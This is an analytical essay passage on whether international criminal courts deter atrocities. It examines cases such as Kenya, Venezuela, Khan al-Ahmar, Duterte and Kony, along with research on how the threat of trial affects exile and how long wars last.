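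The prosecutor opened a preliminary examination in 2008 and repeatedly warned Kenya to try the culprits itself. William Ruto, a leading politician, reportedly joked that the ICC would need 90 years to do anything. Parliament refused to create a special domestic tribunal. Dutton and Alleblas cite the argument that such a tribunal could have prosecuted hundreds of people, while the ICC would try only about half a dozen. Many members of parliament had more to fear from a domestic tribunal, and some may have hoped that the ICC would remove their rivals.

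Attitudes changed in December 2010, when the prosecutor named six suspects, including Ruto and Uhuru Kenyatta, the son of Kenya's first president. All six went to The Hague voluntarily the next spring. At their hearing, the presiding judge mentioned reports of hate speech and warned that the court could issue arrest warrants. Within days, Kenyatta and Ruto promised to preach peace. The 2013 election was relatively peaceful, and interviewees said that politicians chose their words more carefully during the campaign and stopped appearing with armed gangs.

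The change in rhetoric is good evidence of deterrence because it came so soon after an explicit threat. The peaceful election is weaker evidence because Kenyatta and Ruto had become running mates. Their ethnic groups, the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, had fought each other after the previous election, but now backed the same ticket and had much less reason to fight. Interviewees thought the ICC charges had brought the two men together; one called the court "the glue". If so, the court helped to prevent violence by giving two rivals a common enemy rather than by deterring them. Also, 18 of the 25 interviewees came from civil society or think tanks, and all were describing events whose outcome they already knew.

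Kenyatta and Ruto won the election, and the cases ended without convictions. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Francis Muthaura, a former senior official, in March 2013 after a key witness admitted taking bribes and lying. The prosecutor abandoned the case against Kenyatta in December 2014, accusing Kenya of obstructing the search for evidence. One interviewee said that "no rational man would really want to testify against the president". Twelve witnesses due to testify against Ruto reported threats, and the case against him ended in 2016.

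The court persuaded six powerful men to appear without arresting any of them, but it could not protect its evidence from a government that two of them controlled. Its threat of prosecution was most effective before anyone knew about this weakness. Kenyan politicians now have a better estimate of p, the probability of punishment, as did the drivers who started drinking and driving again once they saw how rarely the police caught anyone.

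### Fewer killings in Venezuela, without an arrest

A study of Venezuela shows more clearly what a threat can do before anyone can carry it out. In September 2018 six governments in the Americas asked the ICC prosecutor to investigate killings by President Nicolás Maduro's security forces. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla (2026), in *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action*, looked for a sudden change in weekly killings at that date. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend line before the event and another after it, then measures the gap between them.

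National forces, which answered to the president, had been killing about 36 people a week. The estimated toll falls by about 11 a week, or 32 percent, at the referral, though the 95 percent confidence interval is wide (a reduction of 6 to 58 percent). There was no significant drop when the date was shifted six months earlier or later, which makes coincidence less likely.

The prosecutor had already opened a preliminary examination of Venezuela in February 2018. If killings fell only when six governments backed the examination, their support may have made the threat of prosecution believable.

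In December 2020 the prosecutor concluded that crimes against humanity had probably occurred, but killings by national forces did not fall. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla attribute this to "avoidability". They argue that in 2018 the government could still hope to avoid prosecution by killing less, but by 2020 its leaders had decided that only staying in power would protect them.

The data do not establish this contrast. National forces were killing only about seven people a week by December 2020, so there was much less room for a decline. The estimate for 2020 is an increase of 2.8 killings a week, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 3.2 to an increase of 8.9. A 32 percent reduction would have been a decrease of about 2.2 killings a week, which is within that range, so the second announcement may have worked as well as the first. The comparison with local police, who showed no change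 in 2018, has the same problem because they were killing fewer than three people a week.

### What frightened leaders say and do

Leaders sometimes reveal what they think of these courts, as Dostum did in his speech to his commanders. Kony stayed away from the signing of a peace agreement in April 2008 for fear of arrest, according to Just Security. In May 2009 Sri Lanka's president, Mahinda Rajapaksa, told a crowd that foreigners had tried to stop his final offensive against the Tamil Tigers by threatening him with war crimes tribunals, and that he was not afraid.

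Rajapaksa's remark shows that he knew about the threat and went ahead. It is weaker evidence of whether he was afraid, because a president celebrating a victory has good reason to sound brave. Dostum's speech is better evidence of fear, since a warlord gains little by telling his own men that a foreign court worries him. But he might have been trying to impress American allies, and nobody has shown that his troops behaved better afterwards.

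What leaders sacrifice to avoid arrest is better evidence that they fear it than what they say. Kony gave up a peace deal, so he must have thought arrest was a real possibility. But like Ntaganda, he could not undo his past crimes, and he could reduce the risk of arrest by staying in the bush. A leader wanted by a court can often reduce that risk by cancelling a trip, which doesn't make anyone else safer.

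Written orders are also ambiguous evidence of deterrence. Clark recalls that Karadžić would order Mladić to clear out a village but not to violate international law. Clark believes Karadžić was protecting himself and knew his forces would break the law. An order like this proves that the leader who gave it had thought about prosecution. To show that this threat deterred him, a researcher would need to find an attack he called off, or a village his troops treated better than they otherwise would have.

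### How long a protector lasts

Al-Bashir's case shows how little a warrant can restrict a leader whom other governments are willing to protect. After the ICC issued a warrant for him in 2009, he visited Kenya and Nigeria, both member states with a duty to arrest him. In June 2015 he attended a summit in South Africa, where a court ordered him to stay in the country while it considered his arrest. Officials helped him leave hours before the court ruled against him, and supporters met him in Khartoum with a mock coffin for the ICC. The African Union had told its members that they need not cooperate with the ICC. McAllister notes that China and Russia, which had military and economic interests in Sudan, would probably have opposed any punishment by the Security Council.

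None of these protectors could save Bashir from his own army, which overthrew him in 2019. Sudan imprisoned him but did not hand him over to the ICC. Kushayb, who had depended on Bashir, surrendered to the court in 2020, and its judges convicted him in 2025.

In March 2023, ICC judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August, but he later visited Mongolia and Tajikistan, both ICC members at the time, and neither arrested him. Putin does not need a foreign protector, because Russia itself has a veto in the Security Council. It has also issued arrest warrants for ICC officials. His chance of being tried depends almost entirely on whether a future Russian government would hand him over, as Serbia's did with Milošević.

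Benjamin Netanyahu's main protector is the United States. The ICC issued a warrant for him in November 2024, when he was Israel's prime minister, on charges that include using starvation as a method of war. He rejects the charges. The following March, Israel stopped all aid from entering Gaza for about eleven weeks, so the warrant evidently did not prevent a measure closely related to the starvation charge. Hungary, an ICC member, welcomed him in April 2025 and announced during his visit that it would leave the court.

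The United States has sanctioned court staff and campaigned to make member states leave, going further than China and Russia did for al-Bashir. Such pressure can lower the risk for every leader, including some whom Washington would like to see on trial. It also suggests that the US government thinks the court could harm its friends, since it would have little reason to attack a court that everyone could safely ignore.

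Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, had only domestic protection. He took his country out of the ICC in 2019, while the court was examining the killings in his "war on drugs". His successor's government at first refused to cooperate with the court, but the two men's alliance broke down, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte, then 79, at Manila airport. The ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026) records that he was in ICC custody five days after the judges issued a secret warrant. The judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity in April 2026 and later found him fit to stand trial.

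Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026. He denies murder and attempted murder, according to The National's *Ex-Philippine leader Rodrigo Duterte goes on trial at ICC for alleged crimes* (2026). CNA's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial* (2026) reports that the trial is expected to run well into 2027.

Warrants do not expire, so a protected leader has to consider how long his protection will last. Suppose he thinks he has a 4 percent chance each year of losing it and going to The Hague. Over 15 years, his chance of arrest is 1 − 0.96¹⁵, or about 46 percent. If he discounts the future at 10 percent a year, that risk is as bad as a 25 percent chance of arrest today. This is far above the 2 percent in the earlier example of a ruler considering a massacre, although no single year would look very dangerous to the protected leader.

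The record suggests that leaders' protection from arrest often fails, but that a trial does not always follow. International courts charged four sitting leaders between 1999 and 2011: Milošević, Charles Taylor of Liberia, al-Bashir and Gaddafi. All four lost power within about ten years. Milošević and Taylor went on trial, rebels killed Gaddafi, and al-Bashir went to prison in Sudan. These men may have been unusually vulnerable, since two of them were under NATO bombardment when the charges came and rebels were closing in on Taylor. Putin and Netanyahu have far stronger protection than any of the four had.

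The recent withdrawals from the ICC matter more for future crimes than for past ones. A withdrawal takes effect after a year, and the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while the state was a member, which is why it can try Duterte. A leader who has already ordered killings therefore gains little legal protection by withdrawing his country. But if he withdraws it before committing any crimes, he can keep his later crimes there outside the court's jurisdiction, unless the Security Council refers them.

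## How precisely a threat must name the forbidden conduct

Even a court that can arrest people deters someone only if he can tell that it would punish what he is considering.

How specific a threat is depends on whether the law defines the act clearly enough for a leader to recognise it, whether he can tell that he would answer for it himself, and not only his soldiers, and whether the rule was in force before he acted. In 1939 any German minister could recognise an invasion, and everyone knew who had ordered it, but no law threatened to imprison a person for starting a war.

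### No crime without prior law

Most legal systems forbid courts to punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, a principle known as *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"). The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws, and Articles 22 to 24 of the Rome Statute bind the ICC in a similar way. ICC judges must read the definition of each crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy and must resolve ambiguity in the suspect's favour. The principle is mainly about fairness, but it also matters for deterrence, because a rule can't deter people who have no way of knowing it.

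At Nuremberg the Allies broke this principle or came very close. Their charter of August 1945 made it a crime to plan or wage aggressive war. Murdering prisoners and civilians was already a crime, so the defence lawyers aimed their objection mainly at the charge of aggression. The prosecutors relied on the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and other states had renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact made war illegal but did not mention individuals or penalties.

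The judges gave two answers. They said that the Hague Convention of 1907 didn't mention penalties either, yet military courts had long punished soldiers for violating it. They also held that men who attacked their neighbours in breach of treaties must have known they were doing wrong, and that it would be more unjust to let them go than to punish them. The first answer is weak, because there was no comparable practice of punishing aggression. The Treaty of Versailles had called for a trial of Kaiser Wilhelm II, but the Netherlands refused to hand him over. The second answer may justify the convictions, but it doesn't show that anyone in 1939 had reason to expect prison. Yet Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, received a life sentence for aggression and conspiracy alone.

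The ICC could not try anyone for aggression until July 2018. The definition covers only people able to control or direct a state's political or military action, so a president can see that it applies to him. But the member states added so many limits that *Who is Afraid of the Crime of Aggression?* (2021) puts the crime's deterrent value at practically nothing. For example, the court cannot try nationals of non-member states for aggression unless the Security Council refers the situation. Holtermann (2020) thinks there is good reason to expect some deterrence, and uses Danish and British involvement in the Iraq War as his example. He objects that critics demand conclusive proof when they should ask how probable deterrence is.

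### Laws that nobody has written yet

Suppose a minister hears that parliament may make his present conduct a crime. He will go to prison for what he does today only if parliament passes the law, the law applies retroactively, and prosecutors then convict him. If he puts the chances of these at 50, 2 and 30 percent, his risk of prison is 0.3 percent. Under a law already in force, it would be 30 percent. Most of the difference comes from the ban on retroactive punishment, which makes it unlikely that a new law would cover what he does today.

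He may still have reasons to take care now. A cracked dam will probably be standing when the law takes effect, and keeping it in service after that date is new conduct. If repairs take five years, he should start before parliament votes. New courts can also punish old acts that were already crimes when they were committed. Britain's War Crimes Act of 1991 let its courts try certain killings in German-held territory during the Second World War, and in 1999 a jury convicted Anthony Sawoniuk of murdering Jews in Belarus in 1942. The Afghan warlord Dostum seems to have reasoned this way when he warned his commanders about the ICC.

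But expecting a law can also make people rush to act before it applies to them. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that landowners in North Carolina cut their pines earlier when a protected woodpecker lived nearby, before the birds could move in and trigger logging restrictions. The prospect of a law therefore probably encourages care mainly in conduct that will continue after the law takes effect.

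### Who answers, and what he must have known

Heads of state rarely kill anyone themselves, but the doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they fail to prevent or punish them. In 1945 a US military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Critics objected that the prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the massacres.

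Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires more than knowledge. The superior must also have had effective control over the offenders and have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his power. The knowledge test is easier to meet for a military commander than for a civilian.

The rule of command responsibility makes it fairly easy to tell who will answer for a crime, but much harder to tell what a commander must do to avoid liability. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of Congo, for murder, rape and pillage by a militia he had sent into the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops in another country. A commander who read both judgments would still not know how much he had to do to avoid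 conviction.

Apart from such exceptions, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. Many continental legal systems recognise a weaker form of intention called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harm as possible and accepts it. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) distinguishes this from negligence, in which the person could foresee the harm but does not accept it and may wish to avoid it. Recklessness in English and American law overlaps with both, since a reckless person knows of the risk and may hope that nothing happens.

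ICC judges disagreed for years about whether Article 30 covers *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a risk and accepting it. The judges who sent Thomas Lubanga's case to trial in 2007 thought that it did, but the judges in Bemba's case decided in 2009 that it did not. In 2014 the appeal judges in Lubanga's case settled on "virtual certainty", a test that was clearer but also more favorable to people who take risks. A minister who cuts the chance of a disaster from 60 percent to 5 percent gains no legal protection under this test, because neither figure is close to virtual certainty. He also has a reason not to ask his engineers for a better estimate, since they might tell him that the disaster is certain.

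The Yugoslav tribunal was stricter. In convicting Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. The ICC makes some exceptions, such as allowing a conviction for recruiting child soldiers if the accused should have known that a recruit was under 15.

### A warning about one village

Khan al-Ahmar, the Bedouin village that Benjamin Netanyahu held off demolishing, is a good test because the prosecutor's warning was unusually specific. About 200 people live there, east of Jerusalem, on land where Israel plans to build settlements. Israel ordered the demolition in 2009, and in May 2018 its Supreme Court allowed the state to move the residents (McMahon, 2026, *This Village Has Been Fighting Israel's Demolition Orders for Years*).

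That October, with the eviction apparently imminent, ICC prosecutor Fatou Bensouda (2018) issued a warning in *Statement of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court*. She recalled that extensive destruction of property without military necessity and population transfers in occupied territory are war crimes. She named the village but not a suspect, and it was still unclear whether the court had jurisdiction in the West Bank. Two days after the warning, Kahana (2018) reported in *ICC's 'war crimes' warning gives Israel pause over razing Bedouin village* that Israel was hesitating. Israel suspended the demolition that month.

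Israel's foreign minister, Israel Katz, confirmed the connection in a radio interview in December 2019. Fulbright (2019), in *FM*, reported him as saying that the security cabinet saw the village as a "sensitive point" that could decide whether Bensouda opened an investigation, and that Netanyahu had known this while repeatedly promising to demolish the village. Katz was then running Netanyahu's campaign in a party leadership contest, and Netanyahu's opponent quickly said that the government was "scared of The Hague". Katz denied that it was. The admission was somewhat damaging to Netanyahu, which makes it more believable, though he also needed an excuse for his broken promises.

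The ministers seem to have worried less about a trial for destroying the village than about giving Bensouda a reason to investigate everything else, including the settlements and the 2014 war in Gaza. If so, their reason for waiting should have disappeared once she made her decision. She announced two days before Katz spoke that there was a basis for an investigation, and she opened it in March 2021, but the village was still standing in October 2026.

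Bensouda's warning probably contributed to the first delay, but it can't explain all eight years of delay, so other pressures must have helped. In May 2019 the state said it could not act until Israel had a new government, and McMahon mentions reports that the Trump administration opposed the demolition that year. Lazaroff's *Israel's Netanyahu asks court to delay Khan al-Ahmar razing after Blinken visit* describes a later postponement that the state justified by foreign relations and national security. The UN human rights office's *Israel must halt forcible displacement of Khan Al Ahmar* (2026) credits sustained international advocacy.

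In May 2026 the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said he had learned that the court was seeking a warrant for him personally. *Israeli minister shrugs off ICC warrant by ordering West Bank village emptied* (Helm, 2026) quotes him calling this "a declaration of war" and promising to respond in kind. He then ordered the eviction of Khan al-Ahmar. The Jerusalem Post noted that the ICC had not confirmed any warrant, and *Urgent* (2026), a statement by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, records that the court had disputed press reports of new requests two days earlier. But deterrence depends on what Smotrich believed, and he believed that the threat named him, as Bensouda's warning had not. It concerned his past conduct, however, which sparing the village would not have undone.

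### Warnings to all parties

In the same 2018 statement, Bensouda said that violence by "actors on both sides" at the Gaza border alarmed her, and she reminded "all parties" that she was watching. Israeli soldiers kept shooting protesters there into 2019, and Palestinian armed groups kept firing rockets. Of her two warnings, one specific and one broad, only the specific one was followed by any visible restraint. A broad warning is easy to ignore because each side can assume it is meant for the other.

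The comparison isn't a fair experiment, however, because a cabinet can postpone one demolition with one decision and lose little, while the violence at the border involved thousands of people on two hostile sides.

Specific warnings also fail. In *Statement of ICC Prosecutor Karim A. A. Khan KC from Cairo*, Khan (2023) warned that obstructing relief supplies for civilians in Gaza could bring criminal responsibility. Israel halted all aid to Gaza in 2025, after both this warning and the warrant for Netanyahu.

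### Australia and a crime with uncertain edges

When Australia was deciding whether to join the ICC, a parliamentary committee listed the "vagueness" of the crimes the court prosecutes among five main concerns that witnesses had raised. Australia joined in 2002. It later sent asylum seekers who arrived by boat to camps in Papua New Guinea and Nauru, and refused to resettle even those who proved to be refugees.

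A 2021 study by the legal scholar Natalie Hodgson, cited by Dancy, found that the ICC came up repeatedly in Australian parliamentary debates over two decades, particularly debates about refugee policy. Politicians wondered whether Australians might be prosecuted for enforcing that policy. According to AFP's *Australian lawmaker asks ICC to probe asylum policy* (2014), the independent member of parliament Andrew Wilkie asked the court to investigate members of the government for crimes against humanity.

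The prosecutor replied in 2020 that the detention had been cruel, inhuman and degrading but did not amount to crimes against humanity. In *Australia's offshore detention determined cruel, inhuman and degrading*, Williams and Hodgson (2020) judged a future prosecution of Australian politicians possible but "highly unlikely". Hodgson's doctoral thesis, *Offshore Processing Torture*, argues that parts of the policy do meet the legal definition, because the government made conditions hostile to compel people to go home "voluntarily".

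The debates show that politicians noticed the court, but do not show that they treated anyone better. If specialists can disagree about whether the policy was criminal, a minister can easily find a lawyer to tell him it was not. Clarifying a rule frightens people only if it covers their conduct, and the prosecutor's answer made the threat more precise in the minister's favour.

Naming a person doesn't necessarily make the threat more serious either. *Accountability for the Unaccountable?* (Hodgson, 2024) describes how an Australian law firm named Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as an alleged accessory to genocide in Gaza in a March 2024 submission to the ICC. Anyone may send the prosecutor such a submission, so Albanese could infer little from it about his chance of being tried. Hodgson's thesis suggests that campaigners can still use the stigma of international crimes to pressure a government.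 That would be social deterrence, which may depend less on exact definitions.

### Drunk driving and the punishment of risk

A law that punishes recklessness only after someone dies leaves most reckless people unpunished, because most of them happen not to kill anyone. A person commits an endangerment offence by creating an unlawful risk, even if no harm follows. For example, a driver over the alcohol limit commits a crime even if he gets home safely.

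Suppose one drunken trip in 100,000 kills somebody, and police catch the driver on one drunken trip in 500. If the law punished only deaths, a driver's risk of punishment per trip could not exceed 1 in 100,000. Punishing drunk driving itself raises the risk 200-fold, to 1 in 500. The prosecutor also doesn't have to prove that alcohol caused a crash, and the driver faces a numerical limit, which in England is 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

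Legislators could set a numerical blood-alcohol limit for drivers because researchers had measured how crash risk rises with alcohol. Even so, countries chose different limits, and many in Europe set theirs at 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. For newer or rarer dangers there may be no such data, and lawyers disagree about how much risk should be unlawful.

Sachoulidou, who considers such offences for AI, explains the doctrine of permissible risk. A total ban on endangering others would also rule out cars and nuclear plants, so the law permits the risk that remains after everyone has taken proper care. Someone must then define proper care. Industry often helps write the technical standards, and she worries that it may do so to keep its costs down. A company that meets the standard can then argue that it acted lawfully. National parliaments could define proper care instead, but she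 doubts that most EU countries have the expertise. If judges define it case by case, a defendant may not learn what it required until his trial, which comes close to retroactive punishment.

She also warns that new endangerment offences could criminalise too much and hold back useful technology, though she ends up favouring regulation. Another objection is that such offences punish people who have hurt nobody. This objection is weaker where the danger is well understood, which is probably why few people raise it against drunk-driving laws.

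An unclear limit doesn't always weaken deterrence. Suppose an official's dam has a 3 percent chance of collapse each year, and removing each percentage point of risk takes 10 units of money or trouble. In one case, he knows the limit is 2 percent. In the other, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3 percent. The table shows the units he puts into repairs plus his expected penalty. If he is over the limit, the expected penalty is 15 units when "light" and 30 when "heavy".

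| Risk he leaves | Clear limit, light penalty | Unclear limit, light penalty | Clear limit, heavy penalty | Unclear limit, heavy penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 2% | 10 | 17.5 | 10 | 25 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the limit is clear, he does best to repair the dam to 2 percent, whichever penalty he faces. If it is unclear, he does nothing under a light penalty and repairs the dam to 1 percent under a heavy one, so vagueness helps deterrence only when the penalty is heavy. Most leaders face only a small expected penalty from international courts, so vague rules probably weaken those courts' deterrence more than a national prosecutor's.

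### Separating precision from credibility

There is very little direct evidence on how much specificity matters by itself, because threats usually become more precise and more credible at the same time. Britain introduced its numerical alcohol limit in 1967 together with roadside breath tests. Road casualties fell sharply at first, but drivers had gained both a clear rule and a new fear of being caught. Jo and Simmons linked domestic statutes on international crimes to less killing, but these statutes both define the crimes and let local courts try them. In Kenya, politicians changed their rhetoric after a judge warned them about hate speech, but that judge could also have ordered their arrest.

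A better test would compare what happened after the ICC prosecutor's public warnings that named a place and an act with what happened after general warnings issued at the same stage of a case. The researcher would still have to account for the fact that the prosecutor chooses when to be specific. Bensouda named Khan al-Ahmar when a single, visible decision was about to be made, and such decisions may be the easiest to influence.

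## When the threat of trial makes leaders behave worse

Bensouda warned about Khan al-Ahmar before any demolition, when Israel could still avoid the crime she described. A leader who has already ordered a massacre no longer has that choice. The prospect of a trial gave him a reason not to order it, but now gives him a reason to stay in power, because almost nobody can arrest a president whose army still obeys him, and a former president is much easier to arrest. He may therefore fight on in a war that he would otherwise have abandoned.

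### Why exile used to end wars

Idi Amin, whose regime had killed several hundred thousand people, fled Uganda in 1979 when Ugandan dissidents and their Tanzanian allies marched on Kampala. He eventually settled in Saudi Arabia and lived there in comfort. Muammar Gaddafi fought to the death in 2011, although several states had offered him sanctuary. In *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric (2014) argues that exile had become much less safe by then.

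A ruler who is losing a war may want a deal, but his enemies can't reliably promise to spare him, since they can break the promise once they control the police. Exile solves this problem by putting him beyond their reach, but it fails if his hosts give him up, and they have little reason to protect a man who can no longer do much for them. When Charles Taylor of Liberia went to Nigeria in 2003, Nigeria's president announced that he would not hand Taylor over to any international court. Some of the governments that had helped to arrange the exile later demanded his extradition, and George W. Bush refused to meet the Nigerian president until Nigeria extradited Taylor, who is now serving a fifty-year sentence.

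In the earlier illustration of Gilligan's model, keeping power is worth 10, safe exile 0, prison −30 and overthrow −100. If exile is safe, the leader leaves once his chance of surviving in office drops below about 91 percent. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his hosts will hand him over, exile is worth −15, so he stays and the war continues until his chance of surviving in office drops below about 77 percent.

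Before the massacre, losing the option of safe exile matters much less to him. If he sees one chance in five that he will ever need to flee, his expected loss is at most 3 points, a fifth of the 15.

Gilligan concluded that a court would not prolong any dictator's rule. Krcmaric attributes the disagreement to Gilligan's assumption that a country suffers no harm by sheltering a guilty leader, which Taylor's case contradicts. Gilligan's model also requires some heads of state to surrender voluntarily to an international tribunal, but Krcmaric noted in 2014 that none had ever done so.

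### Pinochet's arrest and the years after it

In October 1998 British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London at Spain's request. No country had previously arrested another state's former leader for international crimes. Margaret Thatcher warned that "all former heads of government are potentially at risk". Three months earlier, delegates in Rome had adopted the treaty that created the ICC.

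Krcmaric treats 1998 as the year when leaders began to take international punishment seriously. He calls a leader culpable if state forces under him intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians from one group in a sustained campaign. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) finds that culpable leaders went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders before 1998, but have been about six times less likely to do so since then. His dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), adds that civil wars under culpable leaders have lasted significantly longer since 1998, and that leaders have become about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. He thinks the good and bad effects have the same cause. Leaders avoid atrocities to keep exile available, and those who commit them anyway have nowhere to go.

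The finding about exile is the strongest of the three. Leaders with no mass killing on their record, who serve as a comparison group, kept fleeing at about the same rate as before. Krcmaric also searched for the sharpest break in the exile rate of culpable leaders without specifying a year in advance, and found it in 1997, the last year before the arrest. But few leaders flee in any given year, so a handful of different decisions could greatly change the size of the estimate.

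The evidence on the length of wars is weaker. In Krcmaric's 2014 draft, whose figures are provisional, wars under culpable leaders ended at about four-fifths the rate of other wars before 1998 and about half the rate afterward. He treats the earlier gap as no effect because it isn't statistically significant. But the change between the two periods isn't significant either, since chance alone would produce a change at least that large nearly one time in five.

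Several other things changed at about the same time. During the Cold War the superpowers had reason to look after their clients. When Ferdinand Marcos lost control of the Philippines in 1986, an American military plane took him to Hawaii. Krcmaric checked for this by limiting the earlier period to 1989–1997, and he still found no link between atrocities and exile. That helps, but exile is so rare that finding no link in nine years is fairly weak evidence that none existed. NATO made its first arrests in Bosnia in 1997, and the Rwanda tribunal convicted a former prime minister, Jean Kambanda, a month before Pinochet's arrest. These events fit Krcmaric's broad theory, which is about accountability in general, but they make it hard to attribute the change to Pinochet's arrest or the ICC in particular. Britain also sent Pinochet home in March 2000 on grounds of ill health, which could have reassured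 other dictators.

The fivefold drop in mass atrocities comes from comparing leaders after 1998 with leaders before, without a control group. The earlier years include the Cold War's proxy wars and several of its most murderous regimes, so mass killing would probably have become rarer even without any courts.

There is also some tension between the findings. If the threat of trial stopped four out of five potential mass killers, those who went ahead anyway would be unusually ruthless or reckless, and they might refuse exile and fight long wars even if exile were safe. Krcmaric tested for this in the exile data with a model that estimates the decisions to kill and to flee together, and found no sign of it. Models of this kind depend heavily on their assumptions, so the problem may still exist.

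### Gaddafi, Assad and the rebels who lead from abroad

Gaddafi is a weaker example of this than he seems. On 22 February 2011, four days before the Security Council referred Libya to the ICC, he vowed on television to die a martyr. He may have been thinking of Taylor, but the court's warrant can't have caused a decision he had apparently already made. Krcmaric contrasts Gaddafi with Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who used less violence against protesters and fled to Saudi Arabia in January 2011. But Ben Ali had also lost the support of key figures in his regime, while Gaddafi still had loyal troops.

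In OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, Krcmaric named Bashar al-Assad of Syria as another ruler who chose to cling to power rather than go into exile. Assad fled in December 2024 to Russia, which is far better able than Nigeria to resist Western pressure. He had fought for more than 13 years despite having such a host available, which suggests that fear of extradition was only part of his reason for staying. He also expected to win, and for several years he seemed to have done so.

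Rebel leaders appear to respond the opposite way. Kim (2024), in *The Narrowing Path*, collected data on 452 of them and found that those responsible for serious crimes were more likely to go into exile when their home state was more committed to international justice or the ICC was more involved there. Rebels have to fear their own government's courts as well as foreign ones, so exile becomes more attractive if international law makes an amnesty at home less likely.

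Exile doesn't necessarily end a rebel's war. Of the 91 leaders who went abroad, 75 continued to lead their groups from there. The Afghan commander Gulbuddin Hekmatyar did so for 22 years. A president who flees normally loses his army and treasury, so Krcmaric's argument that exile shortens wars applies much better to presidents than rebels.

### Only where leaders feel safe at home

In a 2017 study of the ICC, which she describes in Just Security, Prorok examined civil conflicts between governments and rebels in 48 countries during the court's first eleven years. She found no evidence that the court's examinations, investigations or warrants helped to end them. These actions made conflicts longer when leaders did not expect punishment at home for their crimes or for fighting the war badly.

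Her explanation starts with the dangers leaders face when they try to make peace. Iranian agents murdered the Kurdish leader Abdul Rahman Ghassemlou during peace talks in 1989, and a Burundian rebel group dismissed its leader in 2001 for talking to the government. ICC involvement adds the risk that a wanted leader will be arrested when he travels to meet mediators. It also makes a national amnesty much less valuable, because the ICC prosecutor does not regard one as a reason to drop a case against a senior leader.

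If a leader expects his enemies at home to torture or execute him, the prospect of prison in The Hague adds little to his fear and doesn't change his decision about peace. Ku and Nzelibe used the same comparison to argue that the court cannot deter such leaders. If both arguments are right, the court has little influence, good or bad, on leaders in danger at home and mainly affects those who feel secure. It gives secure leaders more reason than others to avoid a first atrocity, but also more reason to avoid peace once they have committed one.

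The ICC may get involved in the wars that are hardest to end, which would make it appear to prolong them. Prorok's condition makes this explanation less likely, because the prosecutor would have to choose such wars mostly where leaders felt safe at home. The explanation is still possible, though, because researchers can't observe what punishment a leader expects. They have to infer it from his circumstances, which may also affect how long he can keep fighting.

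### Kony at Juba

The best-known case of a warrant obstructing peace is that of Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, had asked the ICC to investigate the group, but in May 2006, with peace talks about to begin in Juba, in southern Sudan, he offered its leaders an amnesty. An ICC spokesperson answered that Uganda was "under obligation" to help arrest them. The rebels repeatedly demanded that the court drop its case and proposed traditional justice rituals instead of prison. When the final agreement was ready in April 2008, Kony did not come to sign it. That December the Ugandan army attacked his camps in Congo, and over the following weeks his fighters killed hundreds of civilians in nearby villages.

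The warrant clearly made signing more dangerous for Kony, and his situation matches Prorok's condition, since his own government was offering not to punish him. But it's doubtful he would have signed without it. Earlier talks collapsed in 1994, before the ICC existed. In 2007, during the Juba talks, he ordered the killing of his deputy, Vincent Otti, who had been their main supporter within the group. The warrants may have helped start the talks by making it awkward for Sudan to keep arming the rebels. Any judgment of the court's role should also count the fact that there was much less fighting in northern Uganda while the talks lasted.

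### Two men who preferred The Hague

Bosco Ntaganda responded to the International Criminal Court first by fighting and then by surrendering. In 2012, after his own government had left him alone for years, he mutinied, and a year later he asked to go to The Hague. He was still wanted for many of the same crimes, and the biggest change was the danger he faced from his rivals in M23. His case can't prove Prorok's theory, but it supports the theory about as strongly as a single case could.

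Ali Kushayb, the Darfur militia leader, stayed free for 13 years after the ICC issued a warrant for him, and surrendered only once al-Bashir could no longer protect him. The court's mildness attracted both him and the Congolese rebel Bosco Ntaganda, because ICC detention was far safer than a Sudanese jail for Kushayb and far safer than the infighting within M23 for Ntaganda.

Prorok suggests that such surrenders can help end wars by removing men who would otherwise block a deal. There is little evidence of this yet. Ntaganda's surrender was at most a minor cause of M23's defeat, and the regime Kushayb had fought for was already gone when he gave himself up. The estimated short-term rise in killing by well-supported armed groups after warrants is consistent with the other half of Prorok's argument, but the estimate is based on very few groups.

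### Backlash and one-sided justice

A court might encourage crime in ways other than prompting leaders to fight to avoid arrest. In *The anti-deterrence hypothesis* (2021), the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret points to two. A court that reveals its weaknesses may provoke a backlash, and people may romanticise suspects as outlaws. He admits that it is hard to tell how much any of this matters.

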